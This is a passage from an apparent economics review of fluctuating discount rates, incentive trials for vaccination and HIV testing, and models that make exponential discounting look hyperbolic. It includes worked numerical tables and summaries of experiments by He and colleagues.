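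The most effective combination was rising payments, text reminders and ambassadors whom villagers had named as good at passing on news. It raised the number of measles vaccinations by 44%, but each vaccination cost more than in the control villages, partly because the payments also went to parents who would have had their children vaccinated anyway. Banerjee and colleagues compare their Haryana results with a trial in Pakistan, in which the size of the incentive mattered but rising payments did no better than flat ones.

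Reviews of the wider literature disagree. *Interventions addressing routine childhood immunization and its behavioral and social drivers* counts nine successes among eleven programmes that paid households cash for meeting certain requirements, but this count does not measure the size of the effect. The meta-analysis *Financial incentives and coverage of child health interventions* found no significant effect of conditional cash on coverage of individual vaccines. It estimated that conditional cash raised full vaccination by 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1 to 10.

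*Systematic Review on the Impact of Conditional Cash Transfers on Child Health* found three studies of immunisation in sub-Saharan Africa, none of which showed a clear gain. In the two that reported baseline coverage, between 66% and 83% of children already had complete records. Perhaps few of the remaining families were near the break-even point, but that is hard to check. High coverage does not prove it, because the families who still stay away could be close to indifferent or firmly opposed.

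The effect of incentives on HIV-related behaviour depends a good deal on what people have to do. Collecting a test result takes one choice, but avoiding infection for a year takes many. *The dollars and sense of economic incentives to modify HIV-related behaviours* describes a Tanzanian trial that paid people for testing negative for sexually transmitted infections. Payments of $20 reduced infections, but payments of $10 had no measurable effect. In a Malawian trial, vouchers worth up to $16 for remaining HIV-negative did not change risky sexual behaviour after a year. A single reward at the end may be the wrong design when people have to make many choices, and *Overcoming Temptation* (2022) works out how to time a limited set of bonuses during the wait.

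### What varies, and between whom

A trial that gives each person one choice cannot show whether discount rates fluctuate within people or only differ between them. If rates fluctuate, the incentive makes everyone give in less often. If they only differ between people, it permanently changes the choice of those whose rates are just above the old break-even rate and does not affect the rest.

The Udaipur figures suggest large differences between families. The children in the survey had roughly 12 to 18 monthly chances to attend. If every family were alike and drew a new discount rate each month, the 18% completion rate for the five visits would imply that about 97% of children went at least once. The 39% completion rate with lentils would imply about 99%. The actual shares with at least one injection were 78% without lentils and 74% with them. Some families evidently stayed away for reasons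 that lasted much longer than a month, such as distance, distrust or a steadily high discount rate, though bad moods that lasted for many months would produce the same pattern.

A small reward can also tip the choice when people differ in something other than their discount rates. If everyone discounts at 5% a month but some people live farther from the clinic, the reward tips those for whom the journey is only slightly too much trouble. As with discount rates, the size of the effect depends on how many people are that close to going.

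Present bias can also explain the trials' results. In Ericson and Laibson's exercise example, exercising today is worth −2 to someone with a β of ½, so an immediate reward worth just over 2 is enough to get her to exercise. A later reward has to be worth more than 4. For a person with a fluctuating exponential rate, a delay of a few days would hardly matter. Randomly delaying the lentils or the vouchers would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the trials in Malawi, Udaipur and Haryana varied other things.

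Forgetting is probably only part of the explanation. Text reminders alone had a disappointing effect in Haryana and a small one in Pakistan. But a voucher kept in the house for months may be a better reminder than a text message. In Haryana, reminders combined with well-chosen ambassadors, without payments, gave the most vaccinations per dollar.

In the Malawian data, the first ten cents also add far more to attendance than the next ten. Even in the version of Thornton's estimates that lets the effect of money level off, the first ten cents add about 24 percentage points and the next ten add fewer than 3. The density result does not predict this. If an incentive works only by moving the break-even rate, and people's rates and costs vary smoothly, twenty cents should do about twice as much as ten. It would be a strange coincidence if so many people were within ten cents of indifference.

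More likely, the voucher did something besides pay for the walk. Thornton suggests it gave people an excuse to be seen at an HIV centre. In Balaka, a mostly Muslim district where women may have been less free to travel, men were more likely than women to attend without a voucher, but equally likely with one. Drawing a zero may also have put people off. One woman said she had not gone because there was nothing there for her. Thornton thinks disappointment mattered little, though she could not measure it because everyone took part in the draw.

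It is also unclear how many of the people who stayed away were making a bad choice. Among sexually active people with HIV, those who learned their status bought on average only two more condoms than those who did not. Learning that they were negative had no significant effect on how many condoms people bought. The vouchers changed what people did, but someone who saw little use in the result could have stayed at home even at her usual discount rate.

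Evidence from KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, is even harder to explain by discounting. *Do gifts increase consent to home-based HIV testing?* reports that a gift voucher for families raised consent to testing by 25 percentage points. Families received the voucher whether or not they consented, so it should not have changed the break-even rate. Consent was also higher the following year, when there was no gift.

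## How the spread of rates changes the probability of a bad choice

A bonus or a fee changes the break-even rate but not the person's own discount rates. The spread of her rates can also change while the offer stays the same. In the earlier choice between 100 now and 110 in a month, the break-even rate is 9.5% a month, and her mean rate is again held at 5%.

### Normally distributed rates

If her rate follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability that she takes the sooner reward is

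P(sooner) = Φ((μ − ρ*)/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The fraction measures how far her mean lies from the break-even rate, in standard deviations. Her gap of 4.5 points is a long way if her rates usually stay within 2 points of the mean, and not far at all if they often stray by 10.

The table adds a second person, whose mean rate is 14% a month. The standard deviations are illustrative, because how much people's rates vary has to be measured.

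| Standard deviation | Mean 5%: takes the 100 | Mean 14%: takes the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.2% | 98.7% |
| 5 points | 18.2% | 81.4% |
| 10 points | 32.5% | 67.3% |
| 20 points | 41.0% | 58.8% |

As the spread of rates grows, the first person becomes less likely to wait and the second more likely, with both probabilities moving towards one half. Judged by their own mean rates, both make more bad choices. At the second person's mean rate, the 110 is worth only about 95.6, so waiting is the bad choice for her. She makes it 1% of the time when the standard deviation is 2 points and 33% of the time when it is 10. If we think instead that both ought to wait, more spread harms the first person and helps the second.

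Most of the increase in the probability of a bad choice happens while the spread is still small. For the first person, an extra point of standard deviation has its largest effect when the standard deviation is about 3.2 points, adding about 6.5 percentage points to the probability. At 10 points, it adds only 1.6. These probabilities are for a single choice, and someone who had to resist the same 100 every day would face the risk again each day.

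Neither column of the table crosses 50%. *Variable time preference* (He, Golman and Bhatia, 2019) shows that this does not require a normal distribution. If a person's discount factor varies symmetrically around its mean, then at least half the time she chooses the option that her mean factor favours.

Choice noise can also cause bad choices, even when the discount factor is fixed. In one of their examples, a person with a mean discount factor of 0.5 a month chooses between $10 now and $15 in a month. At her mean factor the $15 is worth $7.50, so she should take the $10. With some choice noise and a fixed factor, she does so 92% of the time. If her factor is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, she does so only 80% of the time. When the alternative is $7.50 today, she picks the $10 in 92% of choices whether her factor is fixed or varies, because discounting doesn't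 affect a choice between two immediate rewards.

When choices are noisy, spread in the discount factor can reverse which option a person is more likely to choose. Suppose she can have $5 in one month or $10 in two, and her mean monthly discount factor is 0.48, at which the $5 is worth slightly more. If her factor is fixed, she picks the $5 about 52% of the time. If it varies by up to 0.25 in either direction, with the same noise, she picks the $5 about 48% of the time. On patient days the $10 is worth so much more to her that noise rarely changes her choice. On impatient days both rewards are worth little to her, so noise changes her choice more often. He and colleagues prove that for any mean discount factor and any positive amount of choice noise, this reversal occurs for some pair of options.

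### When more spread means fewer bad choices

Without choice noise, a wider spread of normally distributed rates always makes bad choices more likely. This is not true of distributions in general.

Suppose her discount rate is 2% a month on 70% of days and 12% on the other 30%. The mean is 5% and the standard deviation is about 4.6 percentage points. She gives in whenever the rate is 12%, so she makes the bad choice on 30% of days.

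Now suppose her bad days vary more, with a rate of 9% on six-sevenths of them and 30% on the rest. Their average is still 12%, so her overall mean is still 5%, but the standard deviation rises to about 6.1 points. Since 9% is just below the break-even rate, she now waits on those days and gives in only on the 30% days, so the probability of a bad choice falls to about 4%.

The change that produces this result is a mean-preserving spread, which moves probability outwards in both directions without changing the mean. This is the usual strict sense in which one distribution is more dispersed than another, so the result isn't an artifact of measuring dispersion by the standard deviation.

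Smooth distributions can behave in the same way. If her rates follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 5%, she takes the 100 about 3% of the time when the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, 15% when it is 5, 16% when it is 10, but only 10% when it is 20. Gamma-distributed rates can't be negative, so a very wide spread around a low mean requires a few very high rates and many close to zero. Past a certain point, widening the spread therefore gives her fewer impatient days, but with higher rates on those days.

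More spread does raise the probability of a bad choice if the distribution keeps its shape. Write her rate as ρ = μ + σZ, where Z has a mean of zero and a distribution that does not change. She gives in when

Z > (ρ* − μ)/σ.

If the break-even rate is above her mean rate, a larger σ lowers this threshold, so she can't become less likely to give in. This holds when every rate moves away from the mean in the same proportion, as happens when a normal distribution widens. It isn't guaranteed for gamma distributions, which change shape as they widen, or for the distribution with the 12% days, which also changed shape.

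A weaker condition is often enough, namely that the cumulative distributions of her rates before and after the change cross only once. The wider distribution then has more probability above any rate that is higher than the crossing point. More spread therefore makes her more likely to take the sooner reward if the break-even rate is above the crossing point, and less likely if it is below. When we split the 12% days, the curves crossed at 12%, which is above the break-even rate of 9.5%. If the later reward had been 115, the break-even rate would have been 14%, and the same split would have raised the probability of a bad choice from zero to about 4%.

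Even if we know nothing about the shape, the standard deviation sets a ceiling. By the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that her rate exceeds break-even is at most

σ² / (σ² + (ρ* − μ)²).

The probability is 16% with a standard deviation of 2 points and 55% with 5 points. A small enough spread therefore always protects her from a bad choice, though a modest reduction may not.

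### How often and how much

The probability of a bad choice measures how often she chooses badly. The expected loss also depends on how much she loses each time, valued at her mean discount rate.

Taking 100 now instead of 110 in a month always costs her about 4.6, so the expected cost per occasion is 4.6 times the probability that she does it. With normally distributed rates, the expected cost is 0.05 for a standard deviation of 2 points, 0.85 for 5 points and 1.51 for 10 points. Splitting the 12% days reduces this cost from 1.39 to 0.20.

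The two measures diverge when we compare different offers. The table uses normally distributed rates with a mean of 5%.

| Later reward | Cost of a bad choice | Probability, SD 5 points | Expected cost, SD 5 points | Probability, SD 10 points | Expected cost, SD 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0.1 | 49.0% | 0.06 | 49.5% | 0.06 |
| 110 | 4.6 | 18.2% | 0.85 | 32.5% | 1.51 |
| 115 | 9.4 | 3.6% | 0.34 | 18.5% | 1.73 |
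| 120 | 14.1 | 0.4% | 0.06 | 9.3% | 1.31 |

With a standard deviation of 5 points, she chooses badly almost half the time when the later reward is 105, but she loses very little by mistakenly waiting. When the later reward is 120, a mistake loses her much more, but she hardly ever makes one. Her expected loss is therefore largest for offers in between. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected loss peaks at a larger later reward, because her discount rate is more often high enough to make her turn down good offers.

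A wider spread of rates can increase the expected loss while making bad choices less frequent. If the person with the 12% days is offered a later reward of 110, 120 or 130, equally often, then on a 12% day she gives in only when the later reward is 110. Overall, she makes a bad choice 10% of the time, and her expected loss is 0.46 per occasion. After the split, she makes a bad choice only about 4% of the time. But on a 30% day she takes the 100 whichever later reward is on offer, and she loses about 23.7 when she turns down 130, so her expected loss rises to 0.61 per occasion.

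Suppose a person meets offers at every break-even rate equally often. If she draws a discount rate twice as far from her mean, she loses more than twice as much, because she chooses badly on more offers and the additional mistakes are the largest. Her loss is a convex function of the rate she draws, and a mean-preserving spread never lowers the average of a convex function. So under these conditions, more spread raises her expected loss whatever the shape of the distribution, even if it makes a bad choice on some particular offer less likely.

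### More spread and more impatience

Greater variation in a person's discount rate can make them either more or less likely to take a smaller, earlier reward. Suppose two people have a mean rate of 5%, but one has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the other 2. The person with the wider spread chooses an earlier 100 over a later 110 much more often. But if the later reward is only 103, the break-even rate is about 3%, which is below their mean, and the same person takes the 100 less often than the other, 58% of the time against 85%.

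One person is at least as impatient as another on every such offer only if her discount rate is at least as likely as the other's to exceed any given level. This is called first-order stochastic dominance. If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation, the one with the higher mean dominates, but if they differ only in standard deviation, neither dominates the other.

Researchers who compare people's impatience usually work with discount factors instead of rates, and they study people who choose before they know how patient they will be. In *Comparative impatience under random discounting*, Higashi, Hyogo, Takeoka and colleagues (2017) study a person who chooses a menu (a set of options), then learns how much weight she puts on the second of two periods, and then picks an option from the menu. Suppose Anna prefers one menu to another, and the options found only in the first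 menu pay more early and less late. If Beth always agrees with Anna in such cases, Beth counts as the more impatient of the two.

First-order dominance is not enough to guarantee this. Suppose their discount factors have these probabilities.

| Discount factor | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 40% |

Beth's discount factor is at least as likely as Anna's to be below any given level, so she is never more likely than Anna to wait when choosing between an earlier and a later reward. But if we leave out the days when the factor is 0.85, Beth's factor is 0.95 two-thirds of the time and Anna's only half the time. If two menus differ only in what they offer someone with a factor of 0.90 or 0.95, Anna may therefore prefer the menu that pays early while Beth prefers the one that pays late.

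The correct condition is the monotone likelihood ratio order. Beth is more impatient in the sense of the definition if and only if the probability that Anna has a given factor, divided by the probability that Beth has it, never falls as the factor rises. Here the ratios are ½, 2 and 1, so the condition fails. *Comparative impatience under random discounting* proves the result for distributions with finitely many possible factors, using pairs of menus much like the ones on which Anna and Beth differ.

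The distinction matters for a saver who divides her wealth between money and bonds. Bonds pay more if she holds them to the second period, but she loses something if she has to sell them early. A downward shift in her discount factors, in the sense of first-order dominance, is certain to make her hold more money only in special cases, such as logarithmic utility. Otherwise she may hold less. This can happen, for example, when the factors shift down on days when she has money left over anyway. A slightly lower factor doesn't make her run short on those days, but it can make wealth more valuable to her, so the poor return on money matters more.

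Other orders account for spread. In *Subjective random discounting and intertemporal choice*, Higashi, Hyogo and Takeoka (2009) compare two people who have the same tastes and the same mean discount factor. The person who expects her factor to vary more is more reluctant to tie herself to a fixed plan. In *Stochastic endogenous time preference*, Higashi, Hyogo and Takeoka (2014) let a person's past actions affect her beliefs about her future discount factors, and compare her patience after different histories. They use two orders that combine level and spread. A distribution ranks higher in the increasing convex order if its factors are larger or more dispersed, and higher in the increasing concave order if they are larger or less dispersed.

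First-order dominance and the likelihood ratio order also apply to discount rates, with the direction reversed. The orders that involve spread do not translate as directly. If a person's monthly rate is fixed at 5%, her discount factor is 0.951. If her rate is normally distributed with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, her mean discount factor is 0.956, so she is slightly more patient on average when measured by the discount factor but not when measured by the rate.

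### A lower mean or a narrower spread

Someone who wants to give in less often could try to become more patient on average or to make their patience fluctuate less. The table compares the effects of lowering the mean discount rate by one percentage point and lowering the standard deviation by the same amount. The rates are normally distributed, the mean starts at 5%, and the choice is again between 100 now and 110 in a month.

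| Initial standard deviation | Takes the 100 at first | After lowering the mean to 4% | After reducing the standard deviation by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 6.5% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 5 points | 18.2% | 13.4% | 12.9% |
| 10 points | 32.5% | 29.0% | 30.7% |

If the break-even rate is more than one standard deviation above her mean rate, a small reduction in the standard deviation helps more than an equal reduction in the mean. If it is closer than that, reducing the mean helps more. So a person who gives in only occasionally gains more from becoming steadier, while one whose rates vary wildly gains more from a lower mean. This comparison doesn't consider which reduction is easier to achieve.

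A lower mean discount rate also changes the benchmark for measuring the cost of a lapse. In the middle row, she gives in on 13.4% of occasions when her mean is 4%, but at that rate the 110 is worth 105.7 to her, so each lapse costs her 5.7 instead of 4.6. Her expected cost falls only from 0.85 to 0.76, though it would fall to 0.62 if we kept 5% as the benchmark. Making her rate steadier instead reduces the expected cost to 0.60 without changing the benchmark.

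With choice noise, a lower mean can even backfire when both rewards are delayed, because of the anomaly that Apesteguia and Ballester found.

For the person with a mean of 14% and a standard deviation of 5 points, lowering the mean by a point reduces the probability that she takes the 100 from 81% to 76%. Lowering the standard deviation by a point instead raises the probability from 81% to 87%, because she has fewer unusually patient days on which she would wait.

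## Why a fluctuating rate can look like hyperbolic discounting

An average of exponential discount curves with different rates falls steeply at first and then flattens out, much like a hyperbola, and is not itself exponential. A person whose discount rate varies can therefore look like a hyperbolic discounter, but only under certain conditions.

### Averaging over an unknown rate

Suppose a single discount rate applies throughout a long wait and is equally likely to be 1% or 9% a month. The expected weight on a delayed reward is the average of the two discount factors. After one month the average is about 0.952, almost the same as at a steady 5%. After 60 months it is about 0.28, compared with 0.05 at a steady 5%. Nearly all of the 0.28 comes from the possibility that the rate is 1%, because the discount factor at 9% is close to zero by then. From that point on, the average shrinks at little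 more than 1% a month.

In general, the expected discount factor is D(t) = E[e^(−ρt)], and the discount rate that it implies at delay t is

−D′(t)/D(t) = E[ρe^(−ρt)] / E[e^(−ρt)].

The effective discount rate is a weighted average of the possible rates, and the high rates get less weight as the delay grows. It therefore starts at the mean rate and falls towards the lowest possible rate.

If the rate follows a gamma distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average has a simple formula:

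D(t) = (1 + σ²t/μ)^(−μ²/σ²).

When the standard deviation equals the mean, the formula becomes 1/(1 + μt), the simple hyperbola. The table shows the average present value of 100 received after each delay when the mean rate is 5% a month.

| Delay | Steady rate | One unknown rate, SD 2 points | One unknown rate, SD 5 points | New rate every month, SD 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
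| 12 months | 54.9 | 56.4 | 62.5 | 55.7 |
| 60 months | 5.0 | 8.6 | 25.0 | 5.4 |
| 120 months | 0.2 | 1.5 | 14.3 | 0.3 |

In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998), the biologist Peter Sozou applied this idea to the risk that a promised reward never arrives. If the chance of losing the reward is the same at every moment (a constant hazard rate) and the person knows that rate, she should discount exponentially. If she doesn't know the rate, she should average the discount factor over the possible rates. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the condition for this average to be exactly 1/(1 + kt). The condition is met when the hazard rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which is the gamma distribution whose mean and standard deviation are equal.

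The same arithmetic applies to groups. He and colleagues cite Weitzman (2001), among others, for the result that a group can appear to discount less steeply at long delays even if each member discounts exponentially at a constant rate.

In the last column of the table, each month of the wait has its own independently drawn rate. The expected discount factor is then the product of the monthly averages, (E[e^(−ρ)])^t, which is exponential in t. High and low rates tend to cancel out over a long wait, so no lasting low rate dominates. If each rate lasts a year before the next draw, the 100 is worth about 9.5 at 60 months, between the two extremes.

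*Hyperbolic Discounting is Rational* argues that hyperbolic discounting can be rational for people who are unsure of their own future one-period rates, and that they should then give the far future much more weight than exponential discounting does. Uncertainty produces this result only if the rates are also related from one period to the next. Otherwise, average discounting would still be exponential.

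### Average valuations and actual choices

In the model from the earlier sections, a person draws a discount rate when she chooses and applies it to the whole delay. Suppose her rates follow a gamma distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 5%, and every day she reports what 100 in 60 months is worth to her. Her answers would average 25, and a graph of her average answer against the length of the delay would be a hyperbola.

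Her median answer would be only 12.5. A higher rate always means a lower valuation, so at every delay her median valuation comes from her median rate, about 3.5% a month. Her median answers therefore follow an exponential curve, even though her average answers do not.

Her choices follow the same pattern as the medians. The break-even rate for two rewards a fixed time apart doesn't depend on how far away they are, so she chooses the sooner one equally often at every distance. Averaging can therefore make a graph of her valuations hyperbolic without causing any preference reversal in her choices.

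Averaging also doesn't explain why the median answers in Thaler's survey implied much lower discount rates at longer delays. If each respondent had discounted at her own constant rate, the medians would have implied the same rate at every delay.

### Learning about a persistent rate

Someone who averages over an unknown hazard rate discounts hyperbolically, but she can still keep her plans. Suppose a friend promises her either 100 in 12 months or 110 in 15 months. The friend may go bankrupt first, in which case she gets nothing. Her beliefs about the hazard rate follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5% a month, and she has no other reason to discount. Today the 100 is worth 62.5 to her and the 110 about 62.9, so she plans to wait for the 110.

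A year later, the friend is still solvent, which is evidence that the hazard is low, so her average estimate of it falls to about 3.1% a month. She now values the 110 at about 100.6 and still prefers it to the 100. A person who always discounts by 1/(1 + 0.05t) would instead value it at 95.7 and take the 100.

In general, if the promise has survived for a time s, its weight for a later date t becomes D(t)/D(s). Dividing every weight by D(s) leaves their ratios unchanged, so no plan changes. Her choices could still look like a preference reversal in a single-sitting experiment, because at the outset she would take 100 now over 110 in three months.

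Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, describes a student who does not yet trust an experimenter to pay. She chooses money now over more money next week, but she will wait the extra week if both payments are a month away. If the experimenter is still there after a month, she has no reason to change her mind. Halevy also cites Azfar (1999) for this kind of explanation.

A person could similarly be unsure of her own discount rate. If the rate is constant but she discovers only later that it is 8% a month, she may abandon a plan to wait. But she would have agreed from the start to wait only if her rate turned out to be low, so her earlier and later selves do not disagree about what to do once she has learned her rate.

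Someone who draws a new discount rate at each choice can't use that defence. On the day she takes the smaller reward, her rate has changed without her discovering that the earlier one was wrong, and it may change back the next day.

### A present of random length

In the (β, δ) formula, the weight on a reward drops suddenly between the present and the next period, but measured discounting changes more smoothly. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Variable-Lived Short-Run Selves*, cite figures from Myerson and Green for the interest rates that make people indifferent between a later payment and $1,000 now. The rate falls from 132% for a delay of about a week to 94% for a month, 50% for six months, 23% for five years and 10% for 25 years. A present that always lasted one day could not produce this gradual decline.

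Christopher Harris and David Laibson proposed a present that ends at a random time, in a 2013 article that Yan, Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Value Maximization under Stochastic Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, build on. At every moment there is the same chance λ per unit of time that the present will end. Rewards that arrive before then have a weight of e^(−ρt), and later ones have an extra factor β. The expected weight is

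D(t) = βe^(−ρt) + (1 − β)e^(−(ρ+λ)t).

This is also an average of two exponentials, and it equals the average discount function of a person whose rate is ρ with probability β and ρ + λ with probability 1 − β. For example, if β is 0.7, ρ is 1% a month and the present lasts a month on average, the implied discount rate is 31% a month for an immediate reward, about 15% for one a month away and 1.1% for one six months away.

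However, these two people behave differently as time passes. The person with an unknown rate learns about it and keeps her plans. In Harris and Laibson's model, a new self always takes over with her own present, so the steep part of the curve moves forward with her and she abandons her plans. Whether someone will be time-consistent depends on how her discount function changes as the dates approach, which its shape today does not show.

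Yan and colleagues apply the model to a company whose present-biased managers decide when to pay dividends and know that their successors will be present-biased too. The managers start paying dividends at a lower level of cash than exponential discounters would, which reduces the company's value.

Fudenberg and Levine derive a similar discount function from a different model, in which a patient long-run self shares control with a series of impulsive short-run selves. Each short-run self cares only about rewards that arrive while she is alive, and she survives from one day to the next with probability q. The long-run self can restrain her, but this takes more effort when the temptation is greater.

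In the simplest case, restraint costs γ for each unit of temptation forgone and the person enjoys each reward as it arrives. The weight on a reward t days away, relative to an immediate one, is then

δ^t · (1 + γq^t) / (1 + γ).

If we write β for 1/(1 + γ), this is δ^t·(β + (1 − β)q^t), the same form as Harris and Laibson's function. If each short-run self lives for only one day (q = 0), the function reduces to the (β, δ) formula, and as q approaches 1 it becomes exponential. In this model, how long an impulse lasts varies at random, while the long-run self's discount factor is fixed.

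### A variable discount factor with choice noise

Choice noise can give a person's choices a hyperbolic pattern, like the one in her average valuations. He et al. combine choice noise with an exponential discount factor that varies from one choice to the next, and call this the variable exponential model.

The main example compares the earlier choice, between $5 in one month and $10 in two months, with the same choice a month closer, between $5 now and $10 in one month. The table shows how often a person takes the $5 if her monthly discount factor averages 0.48. When the factor varies, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.23 and 0.73.

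| Source of randomness | $5 now or $10 in one month | $5 in one month or $10 in two |
|---|---|---|
| Choice noise only | 55% | 52% |
| Variable discount factor only | 54% | 54% |
| Both | 53% | 48% |

With noise alone, she still usually takes the $5, because noise can't make her choose the less valuable option more than half the time. With a variable factor alone, she takes the $5 whenever her factor is below 0.5, whether the choice is near or distant. Both must be present for her to usually take the $5 in the near choice and the $10 in the distant one. He and colleagues call this kind of switch in the more frequent choice "decreasing impatience", which researchers usually attribute to hyperbolic discounting.

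When there is a lot of noise, the probability that she picks an option is roughly proportional to how much better it is. Her overall choice frequencies therefore depend on the options' average values, which are calculated with the averaged discount function. Her average weight on a reward is 0.48 if it is one month away and about 0.251 if it is two months away. The second figure is the mean of the squared monthly factor, or 0.48² plus the variance. The average weight therefore falls by 52% over the first month but only about 48% over the second. On average, the $10 in two months is worth $2.51 to her, and the $5 in one month is worth $2.40.

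The effect is small and, in this example, occurs only if her mean factor is between about 0.46 and 0.50. He and colleagues also searched by computer through a wide range of discount factors, noise levels, amounts and delays. They found decreasing impatience in 0.73% of cases and never found increasing impatience. In the rest, the more frequent choice did not change, usually because one option was much better than the other. The model can therefore reproduce the direction of the hyperbolic pattern, but it is unlikely to explain a very large decline in measured discount rates.

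#### The first two experiments

He and colleagues then tested the model on American undergraduates in two experiments, with 39 participants in one and 42 in the other. These numbers exclude eight students who always chose the sooner option or always chose the later one when the later reward was larger. Each participant made 240 hypothetical choices, consisting of 60 pairs of options shown four times each. The sooner option was $100, either now or in three, six or nine months, and the later option came three, six or nine months after that. In 12 of the 60 pairs, the later reward was smaller than the sooner one.

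The experiments showed little decreasing impatience. In the first, participants chose the later reward 65.9% of the time when the sooner one was immediate and only slightly more often, 67.8%, when it was nine months away. In the second, the share rose from 47.6% to 49.1%. When He and colleagues analysed participants separately, only five in the first experiment and two in the second clearly became more patient at longer delays, and nobody clearly became less patient.

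The time between the two rewards mattered much more. In the first experiment, participants chose the later reward 57.5% of the time when it came three months after the sooner one and 73.0% of the time when it came nine months after, although the implied interest rates were the same. This fits Read's finding that people discount more in total over an interval when an experimenter divides it into shorter ones.

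He and colleagues compared seven models of these choices. Five had choice noise only, and two also had variable parameters. The total scores in the table are log marginal likelihoods, which measure how well a model predicts the data and penalise it for unnecessary flexibility. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Total score, experiment 1 | Total score, experiment 2 | Fits best, experiment 1 | Fits best, experiment 2 |
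|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable exponential | −3,011 | −3,391 | 21% | 24% |
| Fixed exponential | −3,070 | −3,401 | 10% | 26% |
| Simple hyperbola | −3,274 | −3,746 | 10% | 14% |
| Hyperbola with delay raised to a power | −3,085 | −3,444 | 0% | 10% |
| Loewenstein–Prelec hyperbola | −3,052 | −3,428 | 38% | 19% |
| (β, δ) | −3,112 | −3,460 | 0% | 2% |
| (β, δ) with both parameters variable | −3,042 | −3,451 | 21% | 5% |

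The variable exponential model had the best total score in both experiments, but the Loewenstein–Prelec hyperbola was the best fit for more participants (28% against 22% across the two experiments). In the second experiment, even the fixed exponential was the best fit for slightly more people than the variable exponential. The variable exponential led in total score mainly because it fitted some participants much better than the rival models did. In the first experiment, for instance, it fitted 18 people clearly better than the simple hyperbola did, and the hyperbola fitted 20 people clearly better, but the evidence from the 18 was stronger on average.

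The Loewenstein–Prelec discount function is (1 + αt)^(−b/α). Averaging exponential discount functions whose rates follow a gamma distribution with mean μ and variance σ² gives the same formula, with b = μ and α = σ²/μ. This hyperbola fitted the most individuals, but its fit therefore doesn't show whether people discount hyperbolically or exponentially at a fluctuating rate.

The evidence for variation itself is better. A person with a variable discount factor and little noise should rarely choose a reward that is both smaller and later, since no discount factor makes it attractive. Participants did so in 3.8% of the relevant choices in the first experiment and 4.7% in the second. The variable exponential model predicted 6.1% and 5.5%, while the noise-only models predicted 8.7% to 11.6% and 6.9% to 8.6%. He and colleagues also fitted all the models without those choices and then used the fitted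 models to predict them. The variable exponential model was still closer than the noise-only models, and it kept the best total score on the remaining choices.

#### The third experiment

Noise alone also implies a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a person picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she should pick A over C at least as often as she makes the more frequent of those two choices.

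A variable discount factor can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Someone might pick $120 in three months over $100 now on six occasions out of ten, and $100 now over $95 now on all ten. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires her to pick the $120 over the $95 every time. But on her most impatient days she would prefer the $95, so she may pick the $120 only seven times out of ten.

He and his colleagues offered 48 students choices of this kind at four delays, repeating each pair ten times. This gave 192 sets of three options. Most were uninformative, often because a student was so patient or so impatient that she always made the same choice. Of the 46 informative sets, 39 broke the rule.

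That count probably exaggerates the evidence. If a student picks the $100 over the $95 ten times out of ten, a single slip in a later comparison counts as a violation. A stricter statistical test found evidence of a violation in 18 of the 46 sets and of compliance in four, and was inconclusive for the other 24.

These violations are evidence against models in which choice noise is the only source of randomness. They do not show that discounting is exponential, because a (β, δ) model with variable parameters could also produce them, as He and colleagues acknowledge. A process in which people's attention moves between the amounts and the delays while they decide could produce them too.

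### Noisy forecasts by a patient person

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) offers a rival account without discounting, in which a person cares equally about the present and the future but sees the future less clearly. In its example, a driver glimpses a distant pothole, thinks it is small and stays on course. When she hits it, we don't conclude that she cared too little about what would happen a few seconds later.

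When their agent considers a future reward, she imagines what it will be worth to her. This gives her a signal equal to the true value plus random error. The error averages zero, but its variance grows with the delay. She also knows what rewards of this kind are usually worth, and the noisier the signal, the more she relies on that prior knowledge. If m is the prior mean and u the true value, her estimate at delay t is on average

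m + D(t)(u − m), where D(t) = 1 / (1 + variance of the error / variance of the prior).

If the variance of the error is proportional to the delay, then D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α is the error variance added per unit of time, divided by the variance of the prior. If the prior mean is zero, her average estimate is D(t)·u, exactly as if she were a hyperbolic discounter. She would look like an exponential discounter only if the variance of the error grew exponentially with the delay.

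With α at 5% a month, she behaves like the fixed hyperbolic discounter in the friend's-promise example. She values 100 in 12 months at 62.5 on average and 110 in 15 months at 62.9, so she is slightly more likely to choose the 110. When the 100 becomes immediate, she values it accurately but still underestimates the 110, at 95.7 on average, so she usually takes the 100.

Gabaix and Laibson show that an economist who did not know how the agent made decisions, and who fitted a standard model to her choice frequencies, would estimate D(t) as her discount function. The economist could not use that kind of choice data to distinguish her from someone who really discounts hyperbolically.

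Patience also fluctuates in Gabaix and Laibson's model, because some situations make the future easier to imagine than others. In the fluctuating-rate model, a person who chooses badly knows what the later reward will be worth but cares less about it that day, whereas in Gabaix and Laibson's model she misjudges its worth. Correcting that misjudgment with better information would improve her choice by her own standards. Her average discount rate is then a poor benchmark, since it partly measures her mistakes.

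The account seems more natural for the consequences of a career choice than for a check with the amount printed on it. But even with a check, the recipient may not know what she will spend the money on or how much she will need it. Gabaix and Laibson expect forecasting errors to operate alongside other mechanisms, including genuine discounting and present bias.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

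Halevy separates three properties that researchers often run together:

- Stationarity: on a given date, delaying both rewards equally does not change a person's choice between them.
- Time invariance: she would give the same answer to the same question on another date, with all the delays measured from that date.
- Time consistency: her preference between two rewards on fixed dates does not change as those dates approach.

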